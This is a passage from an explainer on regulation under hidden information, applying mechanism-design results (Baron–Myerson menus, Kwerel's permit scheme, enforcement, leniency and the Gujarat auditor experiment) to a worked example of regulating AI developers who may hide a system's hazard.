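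A regulator could instead charge the developer a tax in advance, based on her own estimate of the harm. But an optimistic developer thinks the trial is likely to end in approval, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and wants to include more people. The right tax must correct for this, so it depends on how optimistic the developer is. If the regulator asks, the developer will pretend to be more worried than it is, because that lowers its tax. If she charges every developer the same rate per user, some trials will be too large and others too small.

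With a limit on the number of users, the regulator doesn't have to find out what developers believe. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the best one, so they all run trials as large as the limit allows, whatever they believe. The limit also works when a developer could not afford to pay for a disaster, whereas a tax on actual harm does not.

Guerreiro and colleagues' case against taxes applies only to a simple charge per user, which they find does worse than a limit. They concede that a tax could do as well as the limit if it took away all the revenue of a developer that chose the wrong number of users, but such a tax would in effect be a limit.

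Guerreiro and colleagues also judge every outcome by society's beliefs. If the regulator is wrong about the risk, the limit gives her the trial she wants, which may not be the one that would do the most good. Someone who thinks developers understand their systems much better than officials do will find the argument less persuasive. Guerreiro and colleagues accept this, and say that liability works well when developers know much more, the two sides largely agree about the risks, and courts can enforce claims for damages.

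Trial releases already exist. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try out products on limited numbers of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted such schemes, known as regulatory sandboxes. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model that no regulator had ordered. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as an example of a developer limiting a release to learn about the risks.

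Their rule would not lead to a trial in the running example. The average system has an expected harm of 38 and is worth 100, so the regulator would allow its full release at once. She would order a trial only if more than 64% of systems were high-hazard, because in the model she learns at least as much from a full release as from a trial, and she can undo the release if the results are bad.

That assumption does not hold for a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers needed to run it, because nobody can recall the copies. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a case in which the future doesn't count, so a trial can't improve any later decision. They do not consider a trial that the regulator can stop, followed by an irreversible full release.

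Such a trial could be well worth having. Suppose it covers 5% of customers, lasts for a tenth of the product's commercial life and reveals the system's type, and that benefits and harms are proportional to use. With immediate release, the regulator can't add the safeguard later, and the average net value to society is 62. With the trial, it is about 72, even after the loss from the delay. The developer would expect about 83 from the trial and 100 from immediate release, so it would not volunteer.

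But a trial that small is unlikely to reveal a system's type through accidents, because fewer than one in a thousand high-hazard systems would have an accident during the trial. The regulator would have to rely on near misses and on failures that appear only in the developer's logs. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the results of a trial, and say they aim to produce new information, not to extract what a developer already knows. But if the developer runs the trial and keeps the logs, it can hide a bad result just as it could hide a failed test.

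## Offering a menu when claims cannot be checked

A developer's engineers may have good reason to think their system is dangerous without having a log or test result to prove it. The regulator learns nothing by asking them, because every developer would say that its system is safe. But she can learn from firms' choices by offering them all a *menu*, a set of options designed so that each type of firm picks a different one, like the insurer's two policies. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design.

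A menu has to satisfy two conditions. Each type of firm must do best by choosing the option meant for it (*incentive compatibility*), and it must do at least as well with that option as it would by walking away. A monopolist that walks away shuts down and earns nothing, whereas an AI developer that ignores the menu gets whatever payoff it would have under the default rule.

The regulator could also try questionnaires, auctions or several rounds of negotiation, and nobody could compare every possible scheme. The *revelation principle* makes the search manageable. Suppose each type of firm has worked out its best strategy under some scheme, however complicated. The regulator could instead ask each firm its type and promise to give it whatever the type it reports would have got under the old scheme. A firm that lied would get another type's outcome, which it could have had under the old scheme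 by behaving as that type did. It chose not to, so it does at least as well by telling the truth, and each type gets the same outcome as before. The regulator can therefore limit her search to rules under which firms report truthfully.

The regulator doesn't have to ask the firm what it knows. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (Guo and Shmaya, 2025) uses a companion result, the taxation principle. Any rule that turns a firm's report into a definite outcome has an equivalent schedule that lists what the firm will receive for each action it might take, and the firm chooses.

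The argument assumes that the regulator keeps her promise and that any type of firm can give any answer. The second assumption fails when firms have hard evidence, because some can then produce a document that others can't. Munro (2016), in *Little Green Lies*, studies pollution rules in that setting and finds that schemes that tolerate some false reports may frequently outperform schemes in which everyone is honest. This is most likely when it is expensive to get firms to report honestly.

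### What it costs to learn a firm's costs

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out the best menu for a regulator who knows the demand for a monopolist's product but not its costs. For each cost the firm might report, she sets a price and a subsidy or tax. Consumers pay for any subsidy and receive any tax. She gives a dollar in consumers' hands a weight of one and a dollar of profit a weight of *α*, which is between zero and one.

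If the regulator knew the firm's marginal cost *c*, the cost of making one more unit, she would set the price equal to it. But a firm with a cost of 1 could claim a cost of 1.1. It would get terms that let a firm with a cost of 1.1 break even, and it would save 0.1 on every unit it sold. To prevent this, she must let the firm earn at least as much by telling the truth. A firm with a cost of 1.1 could in turn claim 1.2, and so on up the range. The profit she must leave a firm is the sum of these savings over every cost between its own and the highest, so a firm with the highest cost gets none. Economists call this an *information rent*, the extra profit a firm must get before it will reveal its private information.

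The rent depends on how much higher-cost firms sell, because a lower-cost firm that imitates them spends less than they would on each sale. The regulator can therefore reduce the rent by making higher-cost firms charge more and sell less.

To see how far she should go, take the firms whose costs fall in a very narrow band just above *c*. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of firms with costs below *c*, and *f*(*c*) the density of firms at *c*, so that the band contains *f*(*c*) times its width. If each firm in the band sells one more unit, society gains *p* − *c* per firm, since the buyer values the unit at the price *p*. But every firm with lower costs can now demand extra rent equal to the width of the band, and the regulator counts each dollar of rent as a loss of 1 − *α*. The width appears on both sides and cancels. She should stop where the gain equals the loss:

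(*p* − *c*)*f*(*c*) = (1 − *α*)*F*(*c*)

Rearranging gives Baron and Myerson's pricing rule:

*p* = *c* + (1 − *α*)*F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*)

The rule works as it stands if the price it sets rises with the firm's cost. Where the price would fall as cost rises, the regulator has to pool some types, which means setting the same price for firms with different costs. If she values the firm's profit as highly as consumers' money, *α* is one and the price equals the cost, because she doesn't mind the firm keeping the rent it earns from its private information.

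Suppose costs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, consumers buy 10 − *p* units, there are no fixed costs and *α* is zero. Then *F*(*c*) is *c* − 1 and *f*(*c*) is 1, so the price is 2*c* − 1. Three of the options look like this.

| Firm's marginal cost | Price | Units sold | Subsidy or tax | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | Subsidy of 8 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 8 | Tax of 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | Tax of 7 | 0 |

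No firm gains by choosing another's option. The firm with the lowest costs would make 14 on its sales at a price of 3, but the tax would leave it with only 7. The firm with the highest costs would lose 9 on its sales at a price of 1, more than the subsidy of 8 would cover.

If the regulator set each price equal to the reported cost, sales would range from 8 units for the highest-cost firm to 9 for the lowest-cost firm, with an average of 8.5, and the lowest-cost firm's rent would be 8.5. Under the Baron–Myerson rule, the highest-cost firm sells only 7 units, so average sales and the lowest-cost firm's rent both fall to 8. To leave efficient firms with less profit, the regulator gives up sales that would have been worth more than they cost. Averaged over all costs, she loses 0.17 in surplus and saves 0.33 in rent, and consumers keep the difference.

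That gain is small. Consumers would get 36.2 on average if the regulator knew every cost, 32 if she set prices equal to reported costs and paid the full rent, and about 32.2 under the best menu. The best menu therefore recovers only about 0.2 of the 4.2 that consumers lose because she doesn't know the costs.

The pattern also depends on what the firm is hiding. Armstrong and Sappington show that if the firm is hiding how strong demand is, and each extra unit costs more to make than the last, the regulator can get the full-information outcome without leaving the firm any rent. If extra units get cheaper to make, she does best to set a single price without using the firm's knowledge. In their model, a firm whose low marginal costs come with high fixed costs is tempted to exaggerate one cost and understate the other, and over a middle range the two temptations cancel out. A regulator should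 therefore find out what firms are hiding before she adopts a formula.

### Hidden effort and shared pollution

A regulator can often see from a firm's accounts what production cost, but not why. Costs may be low because the firm worked hard to reduce them or because it happened to have a plant that was cheap to run. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole started from this problem in a 1986 model.

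In the lecture notes *Module 3*, Georgiadis solves a version with two types of firm, efficient and inefficient. The numbers here are invented to illustrate it. The regulator pays the firm's actual cost plus a bonus. With full effort, a firm cuts its costs by 100 at a burden to itself of 50, and any further cut would add more to that burden than it saved. Inefficient firms start with costs 40 higher than efficient ones.

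To get full effort from an inefficient firm, the regulator must offer a bonus of 50. An efficient firm could claim to be inefficient and reach the same final cost by cutting only 60. In this model the burden grows with the square of the cut, so the efficient firm would bear a burden of 18 and keep the other 32 as rent. If the regulator instead asks inefficient firms to cut only 60, she can lower the bonus to 18. An efficient firm that imitated them would then cut 20, at a burden of 2, and keep 16. This halves the rent, but it also reduces the inefficient firm's net saving from 50 to 42. If the types are equally common, this is the regulator's best menu, saving an average of 8 in rent and giving up an average of 4 in efficiency. The efficient firm still makes full effort because its option lets it keep every extra dollar it saves.

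Pollution control adds a further difficulty, because the right limit for one factory depends on the other factories' clean-up costs. *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1980) describes a scheme that Evan Kwerel proposed in 1977. Firms report their clean-up costs, and the regulator uses the reports to set the number of tradable pollution licences and the subsidy for each licence that a firm holds but doesn't use.

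Licences are cheapest when firms report their costs truthfully. The price of a licence cannot fall below the subsidy. If firms exaggerate their costs, the regulator issues more licences, but she also raises the subsidy because each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last, and so licences become more expensive. If firms understate their costs, she issues too few licences and the shortage pushes up the price.

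Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the scheme needs a competitive market in licences, which requires many firms. It also becomes cumbersome or unworkable if some firms' pollutants are more harmful than others'. A firm does best to be honest only if it expects the others to be honest. *Citizens' demand for permits and Kwerel's incentive compatible mechanism for pollution control* adds that firms no longer have the right incentive when citizens can buy permits to prevent their use. A version of the scheme with a minimum price restores that incentive.

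Dasgupta and colleagues proposed a tax under which each firm does best by reporting its clean-up costs truthfully, whatever other firms do. Each firm pays the total damage from pollution plus the clean-up costs of all the other firms, adjusted by a sum that its own report can't affect. Apart from that adjustment, the tax and the firm's own clean-up cost add up to the total cost to society. The firm therefore wants the regulator to choose the plan with the lowest total cost, which she can do only if she has the firm's true figures. The drawback is that the taxes and subsidies don't generally balance, so the government may have to cover a shortfall or may be left with a surplus.

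The same article shows that a regulator who receives no reports can still set each firm a tax schedule based on what she expects the other firms to do. This works almost as well as collecting reports when there are many firms, their emissions do similar harm, and she knows the general spread of their costs. Reports are more valuable when there are only a few firms, as with the companies that train the most capable AI models.

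### Options that the two types value differently

When there is only one polluter, the tax that Dasgupta and colleagues describe is in effect a charge for the damage that polluter does. A charge of this kind also sorts AI developers, and trying to do without it shows why.

In the running example, release is worth 100 to either type and the safeguard costs either type 40, so both types rank any combinations of safeguard and fixed payment identically. If the regulator lets developers who say "low hazard" skip the safeguard, both types will say it. If she also offers a payment of 45 for declaring a high hazard and installing the safeguard, both types will, as before, choose that instead. A payment of exactly 40 would make both indifferent, and she could only hope that each chose as she wished.

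Dasgupta and colleagues give a general form of this condition for pollution. A tax scheme can work only if the firms that can clean up more cheaply are also the ones the regulator wants to pollute less. Firms' private costs then lead them roughly toward the choices she wants, and the tax can correct the remaining difference. The AI developers' private costs give them no reason to choose differently from one another.

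The types do differ in how likely they are to have an accident. The regulator can use this by offering every developer a choice:

- release without the safeguard, but pay *P* if there is an accident; or
- install the safeguard and pay nothing.

A low-hazard developer has a 1% chance of an accident without the safeguard, so it expects to pay 0.01*P*. It prefers this to spending 40 on the safeguard if *P* is below 4,000. A high-hazard developer expects to pay 0.15*P* without the safeguard, so it prefers the safeguard if *P* is above about 267. If *P* is between those figures, only the high-hazard developer chooses the safeguard.

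| Payment after an accident | Low-hazard developer's profit without safeguard | High-hazard developer's profit without safeguard | Either type's profit with safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98 | 70 | 60 | Neither installs it |
| 300 | 97 | 55 | 60 | Only high-hazard installs it |
| 1,000 | 90 | −50 | 60 | Only high-hazard installs it |
| 5,000 | 50 | −650 | 60 | Both install it |

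With a payment in the right range, the average cost to society falls to 20, the same as under full information, even though the regulator hasn't read a test result or believed anyone's assurance. The payment only moves money from the developer to the victims, so it doesn't add to this cost. A payment of 300 is enough; it doesn't have to equal the loss of 1,000.

Exempting developers who install the safeguard also slightly lowers the *P* needed. If every developer owed *P* after an accident, the high-hazard developer would still have a 2% chance of paying it with the safeguard, so *P* would have to exceed 308 to persuade it to install the safeguard.

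The range is wide because one type is fifteen times as likely as the other to have an accident. The regulator may need much of that range, because the minimum *P* could rise. It would be 533 if courts traced only half of all accidents to the developer responsible, and 1,333 if the high-hazard developer sincerely believed its chance of an accident was 3% instead of 15%. A payment of 2,000 would work in either case, but if both were true, the minimum would be 2,667.

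### When the developer cannot pay

The menu has the same weakness as full liability, since a developer can't pay more than it has. A high-hazard developer with only 200 expects to lose 30 by skipping the safeguard. Installing it costs 40, so the developer will skip it whether the law sets the payment at 300 or 3 million. The menu therefore can't sort developers with assets below about 267.

The regulator can do better by also charging a fee before release. Suppose a developer that skips the safeguard must pay 25 in advance, which leaves it with 175 to pay after an accident. A low-hazard developer can then expect to earn about 73 without the safeguard, and a high-hazard one about 49. Both would earn 60 with it, so once again only the high-hazard developer chooses the safeguard. The fee can't separate the two types by itself, because it costs them both the same, but it allows a smaller accident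 payment to do so.

But the regulator then needs to know more precisely what the safeguard costs. This fee sorts the types only if the cost is between about 27 and 51. If developers could pay 1,000 after an accident, the menu would need no fee and would work for any cost between 10 and 100. The poorer the developers are, the more precisely the regulator has to know the safeguard's cost, which is the kind of information she lacked.

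Requiring insurance instead would ensure that victims are compensated, since the insurer would have the money, but high-hazard systems would still be released without the safeguard. An insurer that can't tell the types apart has to charge both the same premium. If all developers skip the safeguard, their average accident risk is 3.8%, so cover of 1,000 costs each of them 38. That is less than the safeguard costs, so both types buy the insurance and skip the safeguard. To avoid this, the insurer would have to inspect the systems or make the developer bear about the first 215 of any loss.

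A bond avoids the problem if the developer puts up its own money. But small developers with low-hazard systems who can't raise the sum would have to install a safeguard that costs them eight times the harm it prevents.

### Whether a menu can replace a penalty default

If menus can sort people without requiring anyone to say what they know, the law may not need penalty defaults. When Ayres and Maskin exchanged views in the FSU Law Review, Ayres understood Maskin, one of the economists behind the pollution tax, to be claiming that penalty defaults are inefficient.

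The theory of menus gives some support to that claim. A carrier that doesn't know what its customers have at stake can post one price for limited cover and a higher price for full cover. Customers with a lot to lose choose full cover. Each contract states its own terms, so the default never applies, whether or not the law follows *Hadley*. A penalty default could at best achieve the same result, and it would hurt anyone who failed to opt out.

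But someone has to work out a menu's options and price them, and the customer has to understand them. A carrier handling thousands of small parcels may not bother to offer a menu, and a miller with a broken shaft may not read it. Ayres (2006), in *Menus Matter*, defines a contractual menu as an offer that lets the other side accept more than one type of contract. He expects legal control of menus to matter more where people are poorly informed or have limited ability to reason about their choices. Those people are also the most likely to end up with the default.

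This reply is weaker in the AI example, at least as it applies to the firm. A company that can train an advanced AI system can compare two options, and the regulator has to write the menu only once for the whole industry. But she will find it hard to set *P*, because she doesn't know the accident risks or the cost of the safeguard.

A stronger reason to keep the penalty default is that developers would otherwise ignore the menu. Under a permissive default, a developer that ignores the menu releases its system, pays nothing after an accident and earns 100. From the menu, a low-hazard developer facing a payment of 1,000 would earn 90 and a high-hazard one would earn 60, so neither would choose from it. The regulator could make up the difference with subsidies, but she would have to pay each high-hazard developer at least 40 and compensate low-hazard developers for the risk they took on. Without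 subsidies, no menu works, because every option with the safeguard leaves a high-hazard developer with at most 60.

If silence instead means no release, both types of developer choose from the menu without being paid to. In a private contract, a carrier can refuse to carry anything until the customer picks an option. A regulator gets that power from the default. Maskin's doubt is therefore stronger in contract law than it is here, where the ban gets developers to choose from the menu and their choices reveal their types.

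### Regulators who cannot pay subsidies

Baron and Myerson's regulator pays the lowest-cost firm a subsidy of 8, which many real regulators could not do. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, note that regulators often lack the authority to tax or pay firms. Wei and Zou (2026), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, add that the European Union tightly restricts state aid. After France subsidised a ferry operator to run a fuller service to Corsica, the operator had to repay €220 million.

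Amador and Bagwell study a regulator who can neither tax nor subsidise, and identify conditions under which she can't do better than a simple price cap. Firms with high costs all charge the cap, and firms with lower costs may charge less if they prefer. Firms whose costs are too high to produce under the cap shut down, and it can be worth allowing this.

In the earlier example, with costs between 1 and 2, the best cap is 2. It allows every firm to produce.

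| Policy | Consumers' average gain | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 9.0 | 18.1 |
| Price cap of 2, no subsidy or tax | 32.0 | 4.0 |
| Baron–Myerson menu | 32.2 | 3.8 |

The cap gives consumers almost as much as the menu does, but it does less well when the regulator is more uncertain about costs. If costs were spread evenly from 1 to 5, the best cap would be 4, which would shut out the quarter of firms with the highest costs. Consumers would get an average of 13.5, compared with 15.2 from the menu. A regulator who already knows costs fairly well therefore loses little by using a simple rule, and a complicated menu is most useful when firms differ a great deal.

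Wei and Zou consider a case in between, in which the regulator may tax but not subsidise. Since she can't pay the firm for charging low prices, the only reward she can offer is freedom to choose its own price within limits. Sometimes she does best to leave the firm alone. This is more likely when customers don't respond much to price, when high costs are common or when she cares little about moving money from the firm to consumers. A tax on high prices would then do little to bring prices down and would drive away customers worth serving.

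For cases where the regulator should intervene, Wei and Zou find simple conditions under which the best policy is a "progressive price cap". Prices up to a benchmark are untaxed, and above it the tax rises with the price and may become prohibitive. In one of their illustrations, consumers value the product at up to 1, the benchmark is 0.5 and the tax is half of any excess. A product priced at 0.6 then costs consumers 0.65 including tax, and a firm that charges more than about 0.83 sells nothing. Medium-cost firms all charge the benchmark price, so the regulator can't tell them apart. Only firms with higher costs find it worth charging more despite the tax.

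A regulator who cannot pay subsidies does worse, even if she doesn't mind firms making profits. She cannot reward an efficient firm with money, which would leave total surplus unchanged, so she has to reward it by letting it set a higher price, which reduces sales.

### Regulators who do not know the odds

The Baron–Myerson rule contains *F* and *f*, so the regulator has to know how common each level of cost is. For a new technology she may have no sensible way to estimate this. Guo and Shmaya therefore use a rule that doesn't need these probabilities. They define the regulator's regret as the difference between what she could have achieved with full information and what she does achieve. She then chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

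In a simple case, every customer would pay up to 100 for the product, and the regulator cares only about consumers and has no idea what the product costs to make. If she caps the price at 30, the worst case is a firm with a cost just above 30, which shuts down and deprives each customer of a gain of almost 70. If she caps it at 80, the worst case is a firm with no costs, which takes 80 from each customer. A cap of 50 makes the two worst cases equally bad and minimizes her maximum regret.

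In the general model, the firm may be hiding both its costs and the demand for its product, and the regulator knows only the most any customer would pay. Guo and Shmaya find that the best policy depends on how much the regulator cares about the firm's profit.

| What the regulator values | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Consumers' gains only | A cap on the firm's average revenue, which she can impose through a price cap |
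| Consumers' gains and profit equally | A subsidy on each unit that lifts the firm's revenue to a target, with a limit on the total subsidy |
| Profit, but less than consumers' gains | All three instruments together |

The cap protects consumers, the subsidy on each unit encourages a monopolist to sell more, and the limit on the total prevents it from producing far too much.

In the AI example, this approach reverses the regulator's choice between blunt rules. If she requires no safeguard and the system turns out to be high-hazard, society bears a cost of 150 instead of 60, so her regret is 90. If she requires the safeguard and the system is low-hazard, the cost is 45 instead of 10, so her regret is 35. She should therefore require the safeguard, although she would not if she knew that just one system in five was high-hazard.

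The better choice depends on how far she trusts the figure of one in five. If she looks only at the worst case, she ignores any good evidence she has about the odds, and adding an unlikely disaster to the list of possibilities can change her answer. But if the figure comes from the developers themselves, or from a few earlier systems that may not resemble the next one, she has good reason not to rely on it.

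The menu with an accident payment avoids this choice. Its range of 267 to 4,000 depends only on the two accident risks and the cost of the safeguard. If the regulator has those three numbers roughly right and developers can pay, her regret is zero with either type, even if she has no idea what share of systems are high-hazard.

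## Checking reports and limiting how they are used

A menu with an accident payment sorts developers only if they can pay it and the regulator can trace accidents to them. Otherwise she has to rely on what developers report, and a high-hazard developer that reports a low hazard saves the 40 that the safeguard would cost. A fine deters this lie if the fine times the chance of detection exceeds the 40 saved. With a fine of 400, she has to catch more than one false report in ten.

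*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) surveys research on enforcement and traces this condition to a 1968 model by the economist Gary Becker. In that model, firms treat fines like any other cost of doing business and comply if doing so costs no more than the fine they expect to pay. Compliance costs differ between firms, so the effect of a higher fine depends on how many firms were close to complying already.

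The regulator can check a random selection of reports instead of all of them, as long as developers can't predict which ones she will check. Suppose a check costs 10 and always exposes a false report. If every developer is honest, 80% of them report a low hazard, and those are the only reports worth checking.

| Fine for a false report | Share of low-hazard reports she must check | Average cost of checks per system |
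|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.3 |
| 400 | 10% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 40% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 80% | 6.4 |
| 30 | Checking all of them is not enough | – |

Even 6.4 is much less than the 18 that full information saves. But if a check exposes only half of false reports, the regulator has to check twice as many, and a fine of 50 no longer works. She also has to keep checking when she finds nothing, because effective checks deter false reports, but an agency short of money will be tempted to stop.

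### When fines are too small

The cheapest policy in the table is a huge fine with very few checks. Legislatures rarely allow it, partly because a severe penalty that falls on a handful of firms looks arbitrary. A firm also can't pay more than it has. Heyes cites evidence that large American companies protect the parent company's money by putting their most environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. If an AI developer did the same and left only 30 in the subsidiary, it would be in the last row of the table whatever fine the statute allowed. The regulator could still block the system's release if she found the lie in time.

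The size of a fine matters, and so does how it rises with the seriousness of the offence. A developer that would pay the same fine for hiding one failed test as for hiding ten may as well hide all ten. Economists call the remedy marginal deterrence, which means adding a further penalty for each further step of wrongdoing.

Firms can also spend money on being hard to inspect. Heyes gives the example of a plant that adds clean but useless sections, so that an inspector who samples a few places is less likely to find the illegal outlet. In his model, more frequent inspections encourage such spending and more thorough ones discourage it, so an agency should make fewer, more thorough visits. An AI developer might respond to frequent, shallow checks by keeping fewer written records of its tests.

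Others spend the money on lawyers. William Reilly, who ran the EPA under the first President Bush, said that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court. In one model that Heyes describes, a stricter standard increases the fine a polluter faces, so the polluter hires better lawyers, expects to pay a smaller share of the fine and pollutes more.

When fines are low, a regulator who deals with the same firms every year can still get some compliance by basing penalties on each firm's record. Suppose the safeguard costs a firm 40 a year, the law caps the fine at 30 and the regulator checks every firm. If she fined every lie, firms would pay the 30 and keep lying. Instead, she forgives a firm's first lie but puts the firm on a watch list, where she fines every lie, and she takes it off the list after one honest year. A firm on the list can pay 30 every year, or it can spend 40 on the safeguard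 this year and lie without being fined the next, which costs an average of 20 a year. The firm therefore complies every other year, and she never collects a fine.

Harrington proposed a model of this kind in 1988 to explain why American firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time even though agencies hardly ever punished them. In Connecticut, one of his examples, the authorities issued an average of 800 notices of violation a year and imposed 21 penalties, averaging $221 each. The compliance figures need some care, because agencies usually count a firm as compliant until they prove otherwise. A White House study found that 65% of industrial sources broke air pollution limits at some point, but they were in violation only 11% of the time. That pattern fits the model, but it would be less comforting for a product with a 15% chance of a very large accident, because complying every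 other year would leave half the danger in place.

### Leniency for firms that confess

A regulator can save on checks if firms report their own violations. Heyes names Kaplow and Shavell (1994) as the standard analysis. They found that the agency doesn't have to detect violations that firms confess, and that risk-averse firms benefit from swapping an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

A firm will confess only if the reduced sanction is no higher than the sanction it expects if it stays silent. If a high-hazard developer has released its system based on a false report and faces a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 400, its expected fine for staying silent is 40, so it will confess if the sanction for confessing is below 40. But a much lower sanction would no longer deter false reports. If confessing cost only 10 and the developer could leave its system as it was, it would come out 30 ahead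 by lying and then confessing.

The regulator will normally want the safeguard installed as well, so confessing costs the developer 40 before she adds any penalty. If she also makes the developers she catches install the safeguard, staying silent costs 10% of 440, or 44, so she can charge at most 4 for a confession. She therefore has to be almost completely lenient. She can do this without rewarding lies, because a developer that lied and then confessed would still pay 44, compared with 40 for telling the truth at the start.

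The same reasoning applies to accidents that somebody has to clean up. If a coastguard fined tanker captains very heavily for oil spills, captains might stop reporting them, and the oil would spread while nobody knew. Heyes describes a similar model in which firms must report broken pollution equipment and then repair it. If the regulator punishes breakdowns too harshly, firms report and repair fewer of them.

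These models assume that every firm lies when it benefits from lying, but some firms don't. Researchers usually estimate that firms would report something even without any enforcement. If some developers are honest anyway, the regulator needs fewer checks than these models predict, but she can't tell which developers are honest.

### An amnesty for unreported chemical studies

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The Act didn't make American manufacturers test their chemicals. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, the reporting requirement was Congress's response to concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, such as the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused in workers.

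By 1990 the EPA suspected that companies were withholding studies they should have sent. Some had found serious effects in animals and then dismissed the findings, for example because they believed nobody was exposed to the chemical. Companies complained that the fines for late reporting were so high that they dared not search their own files. A firm that searched might find many violations, and it could then no longer say it hadn't known about them.

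The EPA answered with a one-time offer, set out in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company had three months to sign up and then about six months to go through its files.

| Term | What the company got or gave |
|---|---|
| Penalty for a study of effects in humans | $15,000 |
| Penalty for any other study | $6,000 |
| Most that one company would pay | $1 million |
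| Further liability for reporting those studies late | None |
| Right to a hearing | Given up |
| Reportable studies that the company left out | Ordinary penalties if the EPA found them |

The company also had to accept that each study it submitted was a violation, which the EPA could count against it if it broke the same duty again. The EPA announced that it would actively pursue companies that did not join. It later modified these terms in *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modifications*.

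The offer fits the condition for leniency well. It replaced an unknown and possibly ruinous fine with known penalties, and kept the old fine for anything a company held back. The $1 million cap most encouraged the companies with the most to report. A company reached it after submitting 167 animal studies and could submit more for free, so it had good reason to send in anything doubtful. But the cap also meant that the worst offenders paid the least per study.

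By 1996 the EPA had settled with 123 companies, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. The agency counts 25,222 initial notices of substantial risk between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, but that total doesn't separate the amnesty's studies from ordinary reports.

There were 123 settlements, so failure to report can't have been confined to a few rogue firms, even though the law had required reporting for 14 years. It is harder to say how much of it was deliberate, because the agreement treated every submitted study as a violation, and a company with a borderline study would sensibly pay $6,000 to be safe. The EPA itself thought some firms had misread the rule, and it spent years afterwards rewriting its guidance.

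The reporting duty still applies only to firms that have something to report. The EPA expects about 550 notices a year from about 35 companies, nearly all of them large or medium-sized, because small firms seldom pay for toxicity tests.

Settlements with single companies can use the same method. In 1998 the EPA accused Hewlett-Packard of several violations of the act, including failing to notify the agency of a new chemical. The company paid $112,750 and agreed to audit its other facilities, with a fixed penalty for each kind of violation it found and a limit of $600,000 on the total. *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* records that the audit led the company to pay the full $600,000, more than five times the original fine.

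### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Regulators often leave the checking to private auditors, whom the regulated firm usually selects and pays. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when a regulator removes that conflict of interest in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants had needed a yearly audit, in which an auditor visited three times and measured pollutants in the air and water. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and it could close a plant that filed no report and cut off its electricity. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the roughly 40,000 that the measurements alone would have cost at a typical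 textile plant. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator assumed that the reports were unreliable and barely read them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. Half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
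- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the engineers to some of the plants that had kept the old system, to measure lying under it. The table compares the two groups at the end of the second year. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

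| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported pollution readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they stood out. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so hiring more honest auditors doesn't explain the improvement.

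About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the reformed system was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because honest reports changed behaviour only where plants expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it took its harshest measures in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

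The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings, though they give reasons for thinking those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

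The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but other things could have changed that year. The researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. The researchers also warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that neither the regulator nor the auditor can choose who audits whom.

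An AI developer would have much more at stake in each audit than a textile mill. A clean report is worth 40 to a high-hazard developer, so it could offer the auditor nearly that much. If the regulator rechecks one audit in five, an auditor caught taking the bribe must lose at least 200 for the penalty to deter it. Few auditing firms earn enough from one kind of work to lose that much, so the regulator would need to recheck more often or punish the developer too. Random assignment is also harder with few developers and few qualified auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, but these also give the auditor and client more time to become friends.

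### Reports from inside the firm

An employee can tell the regulator things an auditor may never find, such as the fact that a test took place. This is valuable because a developer with a bad result can otherwise pass as one that never tested.

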